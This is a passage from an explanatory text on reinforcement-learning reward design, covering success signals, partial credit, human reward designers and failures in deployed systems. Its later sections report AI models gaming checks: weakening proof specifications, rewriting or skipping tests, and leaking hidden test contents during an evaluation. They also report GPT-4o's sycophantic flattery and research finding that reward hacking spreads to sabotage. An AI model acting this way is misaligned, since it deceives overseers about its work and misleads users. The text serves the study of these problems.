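Success-or-failure feedback also gives a model nothing to learn from on problems it always fails when the trainer has no demonstrations for them. Partial credit is the obvious alternative, but its value depends on what it measures.

*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two signals on programs that must come with a proof. A *program verifier* tries to prove that a program meets a formal specification on every possible input, whereas tests run it on only a few chosen inputs. The verifier usually needs annotations in the code, such as a statement that stays true each time a loop repeats. In the repair task, the model received a correct program and wrote the annotations. In the generation task, it received only the specification and wrote both the program and the annotations. The model could submit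 a draft, read the verifier's error messages and revise, for up to 20 turns.

The success signal was 1 for a complete, honest proof and 0 otherwise. The graded reward gave up to 1 point for the share of the required conditions that the verifier could prove, plus 2 points for a complete proof. Any complete proof therefore scored at least twice as much as the best incomplete one. Ma and colleagues fixed the list of conditions in advance, so the model couldn't earn points by proving trivial statements it had made up.

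| Training | Repair | Generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| Copying finished proofs | 60.9% | 53.2% |
| Success signal | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Graded reward | 76.7% | 93.5% |

The 1.5-point gap on repair amounts to only a few problems, but the 22.5-point gap on generation is much too large to dismiss. On generation, a second model helped to finish the proofs, and this helper differed between runs because each was trained with its run's kind of reward. But the graded reward reached 88.7 per cent even without a helper, so the helper can't account for most of the difference.

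The average starting success rate cannot either, as it was almost the same for the two tasks. But the same average can go with very different shares of groups that contain both successes and failures. If the model solves every problem two thirds of the time, 96 per cent of groups of eight contain both. If it always solves two thirds of the problems and never solves the rest, no group does.

Ma and colleagues attribute the gap to groups in which every attempt failed, which suggests that the generation problems included more that the model hardly ever solved. Generation also requires both the program and the proof to be correct. Under the success signal, a good program with one missing annotation gets the same 0 as a program that doesn't run. The graded reward distinguishes the two, much as a count of correct actions helps an agent open a combination lock.

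In Ma and colleagues' experiment, copying finished proofs made the model worse than no training, whereas in Sagtani and Garg's experiment copying had provided nearly all of the improvement. The likely reason is that Sagtani and Garg tested the model on the same kind of single answer that it had copied. Ma and colleagues' model spent most of its work revising, which it couldn't learn from finished proofs because they contained no failed drafts or error messages. ALVINN's recordings of good driving likewise didn't show how to correct mistakes.

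A program verifier comes close to an exact success check, but a model can still cheat by weakening the specification or inserting an assumption that the verifier accepts without proof. Ma and colleagues compared every submission with the original specification and searched it for such assumptions. They deducted 1 point and withheld the bonus for changing the specification, and deducted 3 points for assuming what the model was supposed to prove, so either form of cheating scored lower than an honest partial proof.

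Mathematicians have a similar tool in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, described in *Nature* in 2025, learned by reinforcement learning to write proofs that pass Lean's checks, and solved three of the six problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. With a checker like this, almost all false passes come from formal statements that don't capture what people meant.

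That remaining gap can be large in practical work. Ma and colleagues also had a model fix reported faults in real software projects. The model had to submit a correction to the project's code and a separate, formally proved program that described the required behaviour. The verifier checked only the separate program. After training, the proof was complete in up to 89.9 per cent of cases, but the correction passed the project's own hidden tests in at most 72.5 per cent.

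### Partial credit for a slow program

*Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026) found that partial credit did not help when training a language model on programming contest problems. A contest program has to give the right answers and finish within a time limit, even on large inputs. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model with success signals of increasing strictness. The loosest signal required a program to pass only the tests with inputs shorter than 100 characters, and the strictest required it to pass all the tests.

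With stricter signals, fewer programs ran out of time or memory on hard problems, but more gave wrong answers, and the share of problems solved hardly changed. In one problem, bars fall through a grid until they land on something. The loosely trained model, which was trained on small tests, tried a fast method and, when that failed, switched to simulating the fall step by step, which passed in all five attempts. The strictly trained model kept adjusting the fast method and failed all five. Another problem required finding a very long palindrome divisible by a given number. The loosely trained model submitted a slow search that always timed out, while the strictly trained one found a fast method in one of five attempts.

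Zheng and colleagues then tried to combine the advantages of both by giving a program a sixth of a point for each level of strictness it passed. The resulting models made the same trade-off as the others. A smoother version of the partial credit did slightly worse.

The shaped reward equals the average of the six success signals. If training penalized moving away from the starting policy, the best policy for this average would be the geometric mean of the best policies for each signal alone, rescaled so that the probabilities total 1. The training used no such penalty, so this only suggests why the models stayed on the same curve.

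What the partial credit measured also matters. A slow program that handles inputs up to 10,000 characters earns half a point, but it usually uses a different method from a fast program and isn't halfway to one. A fast program that fails on a tiny input because of a small mistake earns nothing, even if changing one line would fix it. In the proof task, by contrast, every condition the verifier could prove was one that a complete solution also needed.

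More informative feedback improved accuracy slightly. Zheng and colleagues trained the model to fix its failed programs, showing it each program with a summary of how the tests had failed. Its accuracy on the whole benchmark was 62.6 per cent, compared with 61.2 per cent for a model that got the same number of extra attempts without this information. In their other settings, the gains were smaller and less consistent.

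### Partial credit from a checklist

Many requests to a language model cannot be checked exactly. Suppose a user asks for exactly three bullet points that mention Paris and avoid the word "travel". Dash and colleagues used a language model to break such requests into checklists, had another model judge each item, and used the share of satisfied items as the reward. A response that meets two of the three requirements gets a reward of 2/3.

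They analysed when this brings training closer to what a perfect pass-or-fail judge would produce. Separate judgments are individually noisy, but averaging them cancels some of the noise. The cost is that a response with one serious fault gets most of the reward. For example, suppose that a judge who gives a single verdict wrongly accepts 20 per cent of bad responses, and that a checklist judge is right about each of ten items 95 per cent of the time:

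| Response | Correct strict score | Average checklist score | Mean squared error, checklist | Mean squared error, single verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meets 1 of 10 requirements | 0 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Meets 9 of 10 requirements | 0 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.20 |

The checklist is much more accurate for bad responses and much less accurate for near misses. This tradeoff is worthwhile early in training, when most responses are bad, but later the model could get little additional reward for meeting the last requirement. Training on checklists improved accuracy on the instruction-following test by up to 11.1 points, measured by exact rules that the model hadn't trained on.

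### Guessing and admitting doubt

Two models can succeed equally often but fail in very different ways. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) trained small models to disprove false mathematical statements, each made by removing a condition from a true theorem. For example, if a sequence of continuous functions converges uniformly, its limit is continuous. Without the word "uniformly" this is false, and the functions xⁿ from 0 to 1 are a counterexample. A program checked whether the model's example met each remaining condition and whether it made the conclusion false.

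All of the models first copied 1,000 counterexamples. Some then trained with a sparse reward, which was 1 if the example made the conclusion false, 0 if it didn't, and −1 if the program couldn't read it. Others trained with a dense reward that gave partial credit for meeting the remaining conditions. Zouak and colleagues also showed the models true theorems, to see whether they would recognise that no counterexample exists:

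| Training | Valid counterexamples to false statements | True theorems recognised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 27% |
| Copying | 35% | 0% |
| Copying, then dense reward | 50% | 34% |
| Copying, then sparse reward | 50% | 65% |

Every statement in the demonstrations was false, so the model trained to copy them learned to produce a counterexample to any statement, even a true one. For example, it gave xⁿ as a counterexample to the true theorem about continuous functions.

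Partial credit didn't raise the success rate, probably because success was already common enough. After copying demonstrations, the model's examples made the conclusion false 41 per cent of the time. If that rate had been the same for every statement, 85 per cent of groups of four examples would have contained both a success and a failure.

The models differed in what they did when they failed. On false statements, the model trained with the sparse reward gave up 10 per cent of the time, and the one trained with the dense reward 2 per cent. Giving up scored −0.20 under the dense reward, while a readable but wrong example scored between 0.10 and 0.35. Under the sparse reward, both scored 0. Zouak and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to the partial credit. But the dense reward also included a 0.30 penalty for giving up, and because the experiment changed the two together, it can't separate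 their effects. When the researchers asked the models directly whether a theorem was true, the two rewards led to similar results on average over four training runs.

The sparse reward was also flawed because it ignored the remaining conditions. In the final test, 59 per cent of the model's examples made the conclusion false but only 50 per cent were valid, so about 15 per cent of the examples that would have earned the reward were invalid.

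A success signal doesn't encourage a model to admit doubt. If its answer is right with probability c, the expected reward is c for answering and 0 for declining, so even a guess with a 1 per cent chance of being right has a higher expected reward than declining. A trainer can change this by subtracting w for a wrong answer. The expected reward for answering is then c − w(1 − c), which is positive only if c is greater than w/(1 + w). The model should therefore answer when it is more than 50 per cent sure if w = 1, or more than 75 per cent sure if w = 3.

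Another option is to have the model state its confidence q along with its answer. Mehul Damani and colleagues proposed in 2025 to add a *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, as a penalty:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability c, the average reward is:

c − c(1 − q)² − (1 − c)q² = c² − (q − c)²

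The average reward is highest when q equals c, so the model does best by stating the true chance that its answer is right. The average reward is then c², which grows with c, so the model should still give the answer most likely to be correct. For an answer with a 30 per cent chance of being right, stating 30 per cent earns 0.09 on average, while claiming certainty earns −0.40.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero. The choice of penalty matters too. If the trainer used the logarithm of the probability given to the actual result instead of the squared difference, a model that gave an answer with a 30 per cent chance of being right, and honestly stated that confidence, would earn about −0.31 on average. It would earn more, 0, by giving a deliberately wrong answer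 with zero confidence.

### Losing variety

Success signals also don't reflect how varied a model's answers are. Researchers often measure variety with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. Pass@1 is the ordinary success rate. A model's pass@256 can be much higher than its pass@1 if it tries many approaches, but the two are equal if it always gives the same answer.

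Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, trained a model of 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems with a success signal, varying the number of attempts in each group. The last column comes from an invented example, explained below:

| Attempts per group | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Chance of learning while missing a rare solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 10.9% | 70.5% | |
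| 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% | 48% |
| 4 | 36.4% | 71.1% | 81% |
| 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% | 84% |
| 16 | 38.4% | 67.5% | 72% |
| 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% | 52% |

With groups of eight, training more than tripled the success rate of a single attempt but lowered the chance of finding a right answer in 256 attempts (pass@256). On tests unrelated to the training problems, pass@256 fell more, from 70.7 to 55.9 per cent.

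Plyusov and colleagues explain this by what a group happens to contain. When a group includes both successes and failures, training shifts probability towards the successful answers in it and away from answers that didn't come up, including correct ones. If the model succeeds with probability p, and a particular rare solution makes up t of that, the chance that a group of N attempts is mixed but doesn't contain the rare solution is:

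(1 − t)^N − (p − t)^N − (1 − p)^N

The last column of the table uses p = 50 per cent and t = 2 per cent. Groups of two often contain two successes or two failures, so they change the model less often. Groups of 32 usually change the model, but they also include the rare solution about half the time. Medium-sized groups often change the model while missing the rare solution. Different values of p and t can move the peak away from eight, but the column would still rise and then fall.

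The proposed remedy gives less weight to problems that the model already solves often, by multiplying each group's advantages by the square root of its share of failures. A group with one success in eight keeps 94 per cent of its weight, and a group with seven keeps 35 per cent. With groups of eight, this raised pass@1 to 38.6 per cent and pass@256 to 70.3 per cent. Much of the recovery on mathematics may come from changing the model less, since ordinary training with a lower learning rate reached a pass@256 of 69.2 per cent. A penalty for moving away from the starting model gave a slightly higher pass@256, 72.0 per cent, but a lower pass@1, 37.2 per cent. On the unrelated tests, the reweighting did clearly better than the lower learning rate, with 63.3 against 57.9 per cent.

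A fall in pass@256 doesn't always mean that the model has fewer ways of solving each problem. Plyusov and colleagues also saw pass@256 fall in mazes where only one route counted as correct. The model must have become worse at some of these mazes while it improved at others, which a rising average success rate would not show.

Which model is better depends on how it is used. For a single answer, the model trained in groups of eight is far better, since it is right 37.3 per cent of the time instead of 10.9. But a user who can run 256 attempts and check them reliably would solve more of the problems with the untrained model.

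## Studies of the people who write rewards and give feedback

Most of the experiments so far took the reward, the demonstrations or the success check as given. People usually have to supply these, and each requires a different skill. A reward designer has to turn a goal into numbers, a demonstrator has to be able to do the task, and a judge only has to recognise when someone else has done it, though this can also be difficult.

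### Four numbers for a hungry agent

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, watched 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning write rewards for a small simulated task called Hungry-Thirsty. The participants came from four US research universities, and more than half were PhD students. The task's agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only at the food, and only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry.

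The participants had an hour to choose an algorithm, its settings and a reward. The reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 whenever the agent wasn't hungry and 0 otherwise would have matched the score, and every algorithm on offer could learn from it. But 97 per cent of the participants shaped the reward instead, for example by also rewarding the agent for not being thirsty.

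Booth and colleagues calculated the best policy under each expert's reward, which consisted of four numbers, and checked whether it scored as well as the best policy under the plain reward. With food and water in adjacent corners, 83 per cent of the rewards passed. With food and water in opposite corners, only 47 per cent passed, so more than half of the experts had misstated the task.

One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, which earns 0.3 at nearly every step. Leaving to eat earns less. If the food is nine steps away, a lucky trip earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 on the way there, about 10 for ten steps of eating before thirst returns, and −9 on the way back. That is roughly 3.7 in 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, and on most trips the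 agent would get thirsty before it arrived.

The participant had ranked the four situations from worst to best and given them numbers to match. 83 per cent of participants described doing something like this, while only 30 per cent mentioned how rewards add up over time. Booth and colleagues consider this way of choosing rewards the main cause of the misstated rewards. Participants used each reward to rate the current situation, but the algorithm maximises the total reward over time.

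Trial and error may also produce a reward that suits only the algorithm the designer happened to be using. In a separate survey of 24 practitioners, 92 per cent had used trial and error to design their latest reward. To test for this problem, Booth and colleagues looked at 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct at least in the easy layouts. They trained three standard algorithms on every reward these participants had tried. For 15 of the 22 (68 per cent), a reward that the participant had rejected did much better than the submitted one with at least one algorithm. In one case, a standard algorithm kept the agent fed for 138,092 of a million training steps with a rejected reward, but for only 1,031 with the reward that the participant submitted.

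This test finds overfitting rather easily. Participants tried about four rewards on average, so with three rejected rewards and three algorithms, there were around nine chances for a rejected reward to win. However, a larger computer experiment also suggests overfitting. Booth and colleagues trained one algorithm on 5,196 rewards, first with a discount factor of 0.99 and then with 0.8. The two rankings of the rewards were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07 on a scale where 1 means identical. When they compared four algorithms on 107 of the participants' rewards, the plain reward came first for two of them. Whether a hint helps therefore depends heavily on the learning algorithm and its settings, and a designer who changes the algorithm may have to redesign the reward.

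### Rewards for self-driving cars

Unlike Hungry-Thirsty, driving has no agreed score, because a designer has to weigh progress, safety, comfort, the law and other road users against each other. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving. Eight of the research teams described how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the agent drove acceptably. At least 13 of the 19 rewards were shaped. One penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian.

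Knox and colleagues propose eight checks that a designer can mostly carry out without training anything:

| Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving instead of an outcome, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same |
| Order of preference | People agree that one drive is better than another, but the reward ranks them the other way |
| Risk | The reward favours a gamble that people would refuse |
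| Loopholes | The trained agent misbehaves in a regular way, and the reward pays for it |
| Missing outcomes | The reward ignores something people care about, such as passenger comfort |
| Double counting | Two terms measure the same outcome |
| Trial and error | The designer changed the reward to make an agent learn better |
| Incomplete description | The paper leaves out part of the reward, the discount factor, the length of a step or the conditions that end an attempt |

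A reward that fails any of the first four checks is flawed, and failing one of the others is a warning. For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well and then crashes halfway to its destination. They could calculate the comparison for nine of the rewards, and the crashing car scored higher under seven of them. Those seven gave credit for progress, and their penalty for crashing was too small to cancel it.

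The other two failed the check on risk. A toy reward from Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, shows how this check works. It gives 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash, so the order is right. If the car crashes on a fraction c of its trips, its average return is:

10(1 − c) − 50c = 10 − 60c

This is above zero whenever c is below one sixth, so the reward favours driving even if the car crashes on one trip in seven. By the same kind of calculation, none of the nine published rewards required a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. The most cautious of them would have accepted about 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre. (One of the nine was for a racing video game, where this matters less.)

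A signal that only rewards success does even worse here. If arriving earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a crash is no worse than staying parked, so any chance of arriving justifies setting off. To make a car set off only if it crashes on fewer than one trip in 100,000, the designer would have to subtract about 100,000 for a crash. The designer therefore still has to choose a number, and an agent that has not yet learned to drive well may respond to such a large penalty by never moving. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

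### Reading a written reward as evidence

The Hungry-Thirsty rewards were right more often in easy layouts than in hard ones. *Inverse reward design* is a way for an agent to allow for this. In the paper that introduced it, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that designers write rewards that work well in the situations they have in mind. The agent treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants and works out which true rewards could explain it:

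chance of writing this reward ∝ e^(β·V)

Here V is the average true reward earned by the behaviour that the written reward produces in the designer's test environment, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. An agent with some initial beliefs about the true reward can update them using Bayes' rule.

In their example, a robot has to reach a target, preferably along dirt paths instead of over grass. The designer's test map has no lava, so the written reward doesn't penalise it. Suppose the robot considers two possible true rewards, one that ignores lava and one that subtracts 10 for each square of it. Both lead to the same behaviour on the test map, so the written reward gives no evidence about which is correct. If the robot later finds one square of lava on a short cut that would save it 2 points, crossing is worth +2 under the first reward and −8 under the second. A robot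 that plans for the worst case goes round the lava.

In simulation, this robot entered the lava less often than one that took the written reward literally, even when its sensors had no category for lava and gave only unfamiliar raw measurements. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the same caution would keep it away from an unfamiliar pot of gold. They did not test human designers, and their assumption about designers is somewhat generous, since one reward in six was wrong in even the easiest layouts of Booth and colleagues' study.

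### Help for designers

In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) used the same idea to reduce designers' work. A designer who tunes one reward for five environments often fixes the behaviour in one and breaks it in another. The researchers had people write a separate reward for each environment, and a program inferred a common reward that explained all five. In one study, 30 people recruited online adjusted sliders until an agent in a grid followed a given path. In another, people designed rewards for a robot arm moving near a person and fragile objects. On average, writing separate rewards took 51 per cent less time than writing a single one. In new environments, the gap between the resulting behaviour and the best possible was 70 per cent smaller than with a single reward.

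The advantage was largest when each environment contained only some of the things that mattered. The grid study gave people the right path in advance, so it tested whether they could write numeric rewards for behaviour they already knew was right, but not whether they could decide what behaviour they wanted.

A designer may also not think of the situations in which a reward fails. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes a program that looks for them. After each version of the reward, the program estimates which true rewards are still plausible and proposes the environment in which the designer's next answer would narrow them down most. Fourteen robotics experts from He and Dragan's institution used it to design rewards for a simulated car changing lanes among other cars and obstacles, revising each reward over four rounds. The resulting policies committed fewer violations,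 such as collisions or leaving the road, than policies from rewards the experts designed using random environments or the most crowded ones.

Some of the most useful environments looked easy. In several, the car broke none of the seven rules used for scoring, but the experts disliked its driving, for example because it narrowly missed another car. A success check based on those rules would have passed these drives.

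Other tools tell designers how well a reward agrees with somebody's judgment. The *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*, which Muslimani and colleagues introduced with their toy driving reward, starts with a person comparing pairs of attempts, or of gambles between attempts. The program then counts the pairs on which the reward agrees. Without ties, the score is:

(agreements − disagreements) / number of pairs

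The measure runs from −1 to 1. In the toy example, people would rank a safe trip first, then staying parked, then a 10 per cent risk of crashing, then a certain crash. The reward values of these are 10, 0, 4 and −50. Five of the six pairs are in the same order as people's ranking and one is reversed, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. With a success signal for arriving, the values are 1, 0, 0.9 and 0. The same pair is reversed, and a certain crash also ties with staying parked, which lowers the score to 0.55 under the full formula. Potential-based shaping, which adds harmless hints to the reward, leaves the score unchanged if the attempts being compared start in the same way.

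Eleven practitioners each chose the better of two ready-made rewards for Hungry-Thirsty. They were right 65 per cent of the time when they saw only the rewards (guessing would give 50 per cent), 93 per cent when they also saw the score, and 95 per cent when they saw both the score and a chart. They also found the work less demanding with these aids. But the score depended on a ranking of 12 attempts that Muslimani and colleagues had generated from the task's own measure of success, so the ranking contained no human error and took the participants no time.

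In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave eleven practitioners a harder task, tuning the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. This time one of the researchers had compared the pairs of landings by eye. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time when the practitioner had seen the score and 20 per cent when they had not.

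The groups had only six and five people. The second group's average and standard error imply that one person's reward worked nearly every time and the other four people's rewards almost never worked. The large difference between the groups could easily shrink in a bigger study. People with the score also still changed the weights 44 times on average, against 50 without it, so it saved little work. Muslimani, Du and colleagues therefore had a program learn the reward from the comparisons. A person then only has to say which of two attempts is better. This is closer to judging success than to writing a formula.

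### When a language model writes the reward

By 2026, language models could do much of the tuning. A model writes several rewards as computer code, a program trains an agent on each, and the model revises the best one. A model's first drafts can vary in quality as much as a person's. In one run, a model wrote eight rewards for a button-pressing task. After the same amount of training, the agent trained on the best reward succeeded in 89 per cent of attempts, and the agent trained on the worst never succeeded.

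This run comes from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark for methods of this kind. It compares six published methods on 21 simulated tasks, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 writing all the rewards. The methods' results were surprisingly similar. Of 30 design choices tested separately, only four clearly helped, so even experts on reward design seem to have trouble predicting what will improve it. The four include keeping the policy from the point in training when it performed best and giving the model a summary of the results.

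The models take over the coding, but choosing the best reward still requires a measure of success. Most of the methods used the benchmark's own reward or success check, which was sometimes wrong. On two tasks with a simulated humanoid, walking and crawling, 9 of 67 trained policies earned at least three quarters of the maximum reward, but human raters found the movement of all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote a policy that hopped backwards and another that rocked in place, and both earned about as much reward as those nine.

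### How consistently people judge success

The same benchmark has some of the few figures on human judges. Two of the researchers watched 257 short clips of trained policies and rated on a five-point scale whether the agent had completed the task. For most clips they also rated whether it had done so in the way they would expect. Each saw some clips twice and some that the other had rated:

| Comparison | Completing the task | Doing it naturally |
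|---|---|---|
| Same person, second viewing: identical rating | 84% | 62% |
| Two people: identical rating | 42% | 53% |
| Two people: correlation of ratings | 0.83 | 0.54 |

The high correlation for completion means that the raters put the clips in nearly the same order, although they often gave different scores, with an average gap of only about half a point. Labelling each clip as a success or a failure would probably have removed most of these differences, except for clips close to the line between the two. The raters agreed less about how natural the behaviour was, which suggests that a trainer will get more consistent labels by asking whether the agent did the task than by asking whether it did it well.

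Judges can agree with each other and still be wrong. The ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark's measurements on simple arm movements, but only 0.36 on tasks in which a robot helps a patient. On those tasks the raters were also too generous on average. They could see that the arm had reached the patient, but often not whether the tool was touching the right place. One policy for scratching an itch pressed on the patient's arm with a force of over 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. A judge with a force reading would have failed it. A vision-language model that rated the same clips was about as accurate as the people on poor policies, but its errors nearly doubled on good ones, where a trainer most needs to distinguish between policies.

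These results all come from two raters who knew the tasks well, and only 24 clips had completion ratings from both. The raters also gave graded ratings rather than the success labels that trainers of real robots collect. Luo and colleagues reported how often their classifier was right, but not how often two people would have labelled an attempt the same way.

### Showing or judging

In *Understanding Human Teaching Modalities in Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Knox, Taylor and Stone (2011) had the same sixteen students from a first computer science course teach an agent in two ways. The tasks were to balance a pole on a moving cart and to drive an underpowered car up a hill. In one condition, the students steered the agent with a few keys, and it learned to copy them. In the other, the agent acted and the students pressed one key to reward it and another to punish it.

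The second method, TAMER, learns to predict the feedback each action would get and chooses the action with the highest prediction. It doesn't add up feedback over time, on the assumption that people who praise an action have already considered its later effects. Most of Booth and colleagues' designers seem to have thought about reward in much the same way, but their algorithms did add up rewards over time.

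Demonstration worked better than feedback on both tasks, both during teaching and in the final policies. Feedback worked better on both tasks for students who had already demonstrated the task, and the agents they trained by feedback did about as well as those of the students who demonstrated second. This suggests that people judge a task better once they have done it themselves, though few students had demonstrated first. Partway through the study, the researchers began telling students to give feedback more often. Results then improved for feedback but, oddly, for demonstration too. Because there were so few students, the researchers ran no significance tests, and they warn against concluding that one method is better in general.

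The policies that copied demonstrations never did better than the students who had demonstrated, while the policies trained on feedback did at least as well as they had during teaching. Demonstrating a task also requires suitable controls, which may be hard to provide for an arm with many joints. Giving feedback requires only the same two keys for any task.

TAMER's feedback judges single actions, so even this experiment didn't include a success signal for a whole attempt. None of these studies had the same people demonstrate a task, write a reward for it and label attempts as successes or failures. A fair comparison would give each method the same hours of human work, including time spent on practice, faulty first versions and checking the result. Without such a comparison, the view that success labels require the least from people is based on separate experiments with different people and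 tasks.

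## Records from training runs and products

Some of the evidence on teaching signals comes from developers who trained a system for their own purposes and then published an account of what went wrong. These accounts can show that a failure happens, and often how, but not how common it is, because nobody counts the runs that went well. They usually can't show whether demonstrations would have done better either, because few developers train the same system twice. Research papers have the opposite bias. Verma (2026) points out in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* that the published record consists mostly of the small fraction of runs that worked.

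### A boat that never finished the race

In CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, most people try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that the company trained on this score, assuming that a high score would mean a good race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, arriving each time just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20 per cent more on average than human players.

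Leaving the peg beside its hole was a failure of learning, since full insertion would have scored higher. The boat, however, learned to score very well. According to OpenAI, it earned more points by circling than it could have by completing the course normally, so more training would only have made the circling more efficient. DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaped reward that changed the best policy because it wasn't potential-based. In OpenAI's account, though, the points seem to have been the whole reward, with no separate reward for finishing that they could supplement.

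Rewarding the boat only for finishing would have ruled out the loop, because a boat that circles forever gets 0. But the first reward would have taken longer to reach. If the course had ten difficult stretches and an untrained boat got through each one 30 per cent of the time, it would finish about once in 170,000 races. A boat that earns points for targets might get its first reward within seconds.

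The designer could shorten the wait by adding a potential based on progress around the course, which would still make circling worthless. The designer could also start attempts near the finish line if the game allowed it.

Even then, the signal would leave out part of what people mean by a good race, because a boat that finished last and on fire would still count as a success. A discount factor below 1 would favour speed, and counting only first place as success would reward beating the other boats. But a beginner would win even less often than it finished, so it would have fewer successes to learn from.

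OpenAI suggested demonstrations as a remedy because nearly all human players would head for the finish. It also thought a very small amount of human feedback on the agent's attempts might have been enough. Both suggestions are plausible, but the post reports no test of either.

OpenAI also proposed inferring a common-sense reward from many similar games, most of which reward finishing. It warned that if most racing games penalize leaving the road only slightly, an agent might treat leaving the road as harmless in a setting where it is dangerous.

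### Users who liked being flattered

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please users. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

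OpenAI trains models such as GPT‑4o first on ideal responses and then by reinforcement learning, with a weighted combination of reward signals. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Like a success signal, this feedback is binary, but it records whether the user liked the response at that moment rather than whether it succeeded. The two often agree, and OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes like bad advice. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the update, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

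How much harm such a signal does depends on its weight. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and gets a thumbs-up 60 per cent of the time, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and gets a thumbs-up 80 per cent of the time. If the thumbs have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the average rewards are:

frank: 0.9 − 0.3w

flattering: 0.6 + 0.2w

The frank answer gets a higher reward as long as w is below 0.6. Above that, the best policy switches to flattery, though neither signal has changed. OpenAI describes roughly this mechanism. Its update also included changes to memory and more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and published no results for a model trained without the thumbs ratings.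 The ratings are therefore a likely contributor, but the evidence doesn't show that they would have caused the problem alone.

The tests before release didn't catch the model's sycophancy, and none of those used to decide whether to release it measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between pairs of responses, and how they used the product. These measure much the same kind of approval that the new signal rewarded, so a model that had learned to win approval would likely do well on them. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. It then added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking a release over such faults even when users' ratings are good.

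This process began with training on demonstrations of ideal responses, but later rewards still changed the model's manner. A model trained only on the demonstrations might have flattered users less, though it would also have missed any improvements from reinforcement learning.

### Tests that a model can tamper with

The trainer wants a working program, but the success check measures only the test results. Although tests seem much harder to satisfy than a user, a model that can edit files may find it easier to change the results than to write a working program, for example by rewriting the tests or marking the difficult ones to be skipped. DeepSeek avoided learned scorers partly because models exploit them in long training runs, but a model can also exploit a fixed rule if it can reach the files the rule depends on.

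Hiding the tests helps only if the model can't find out what they contain. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from June 2026, when the evaluation organisation METR examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. The model put code into its intermediate submissions that exposed information about a hidden test suite. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup.

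Better tests may not be a sufficient answer to reward hacking, because the damage can spread beyond broken programs. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported this in November 2025 in a study of production coding environments. Højmark and colleagues summarise this line of work as showing that training on open reward hacking makes models misbehave more on prompts unlike those in training, and that this can include sabotaging research. Their explanation is that the model comes to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task. Each time a hack succeeds, training rewards the model for doing something the developer didn't want.

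One countermeasure, *inoculation prompting*, targets that lesson rather than the hack. The training instructions tell the model that the shortcut is allowed, so taking it doesn't go against them. This doesn't make the programs work, and Højmark and colleagues describe the method as a partial remedy that can still leave unwanted behaviour in other settings.

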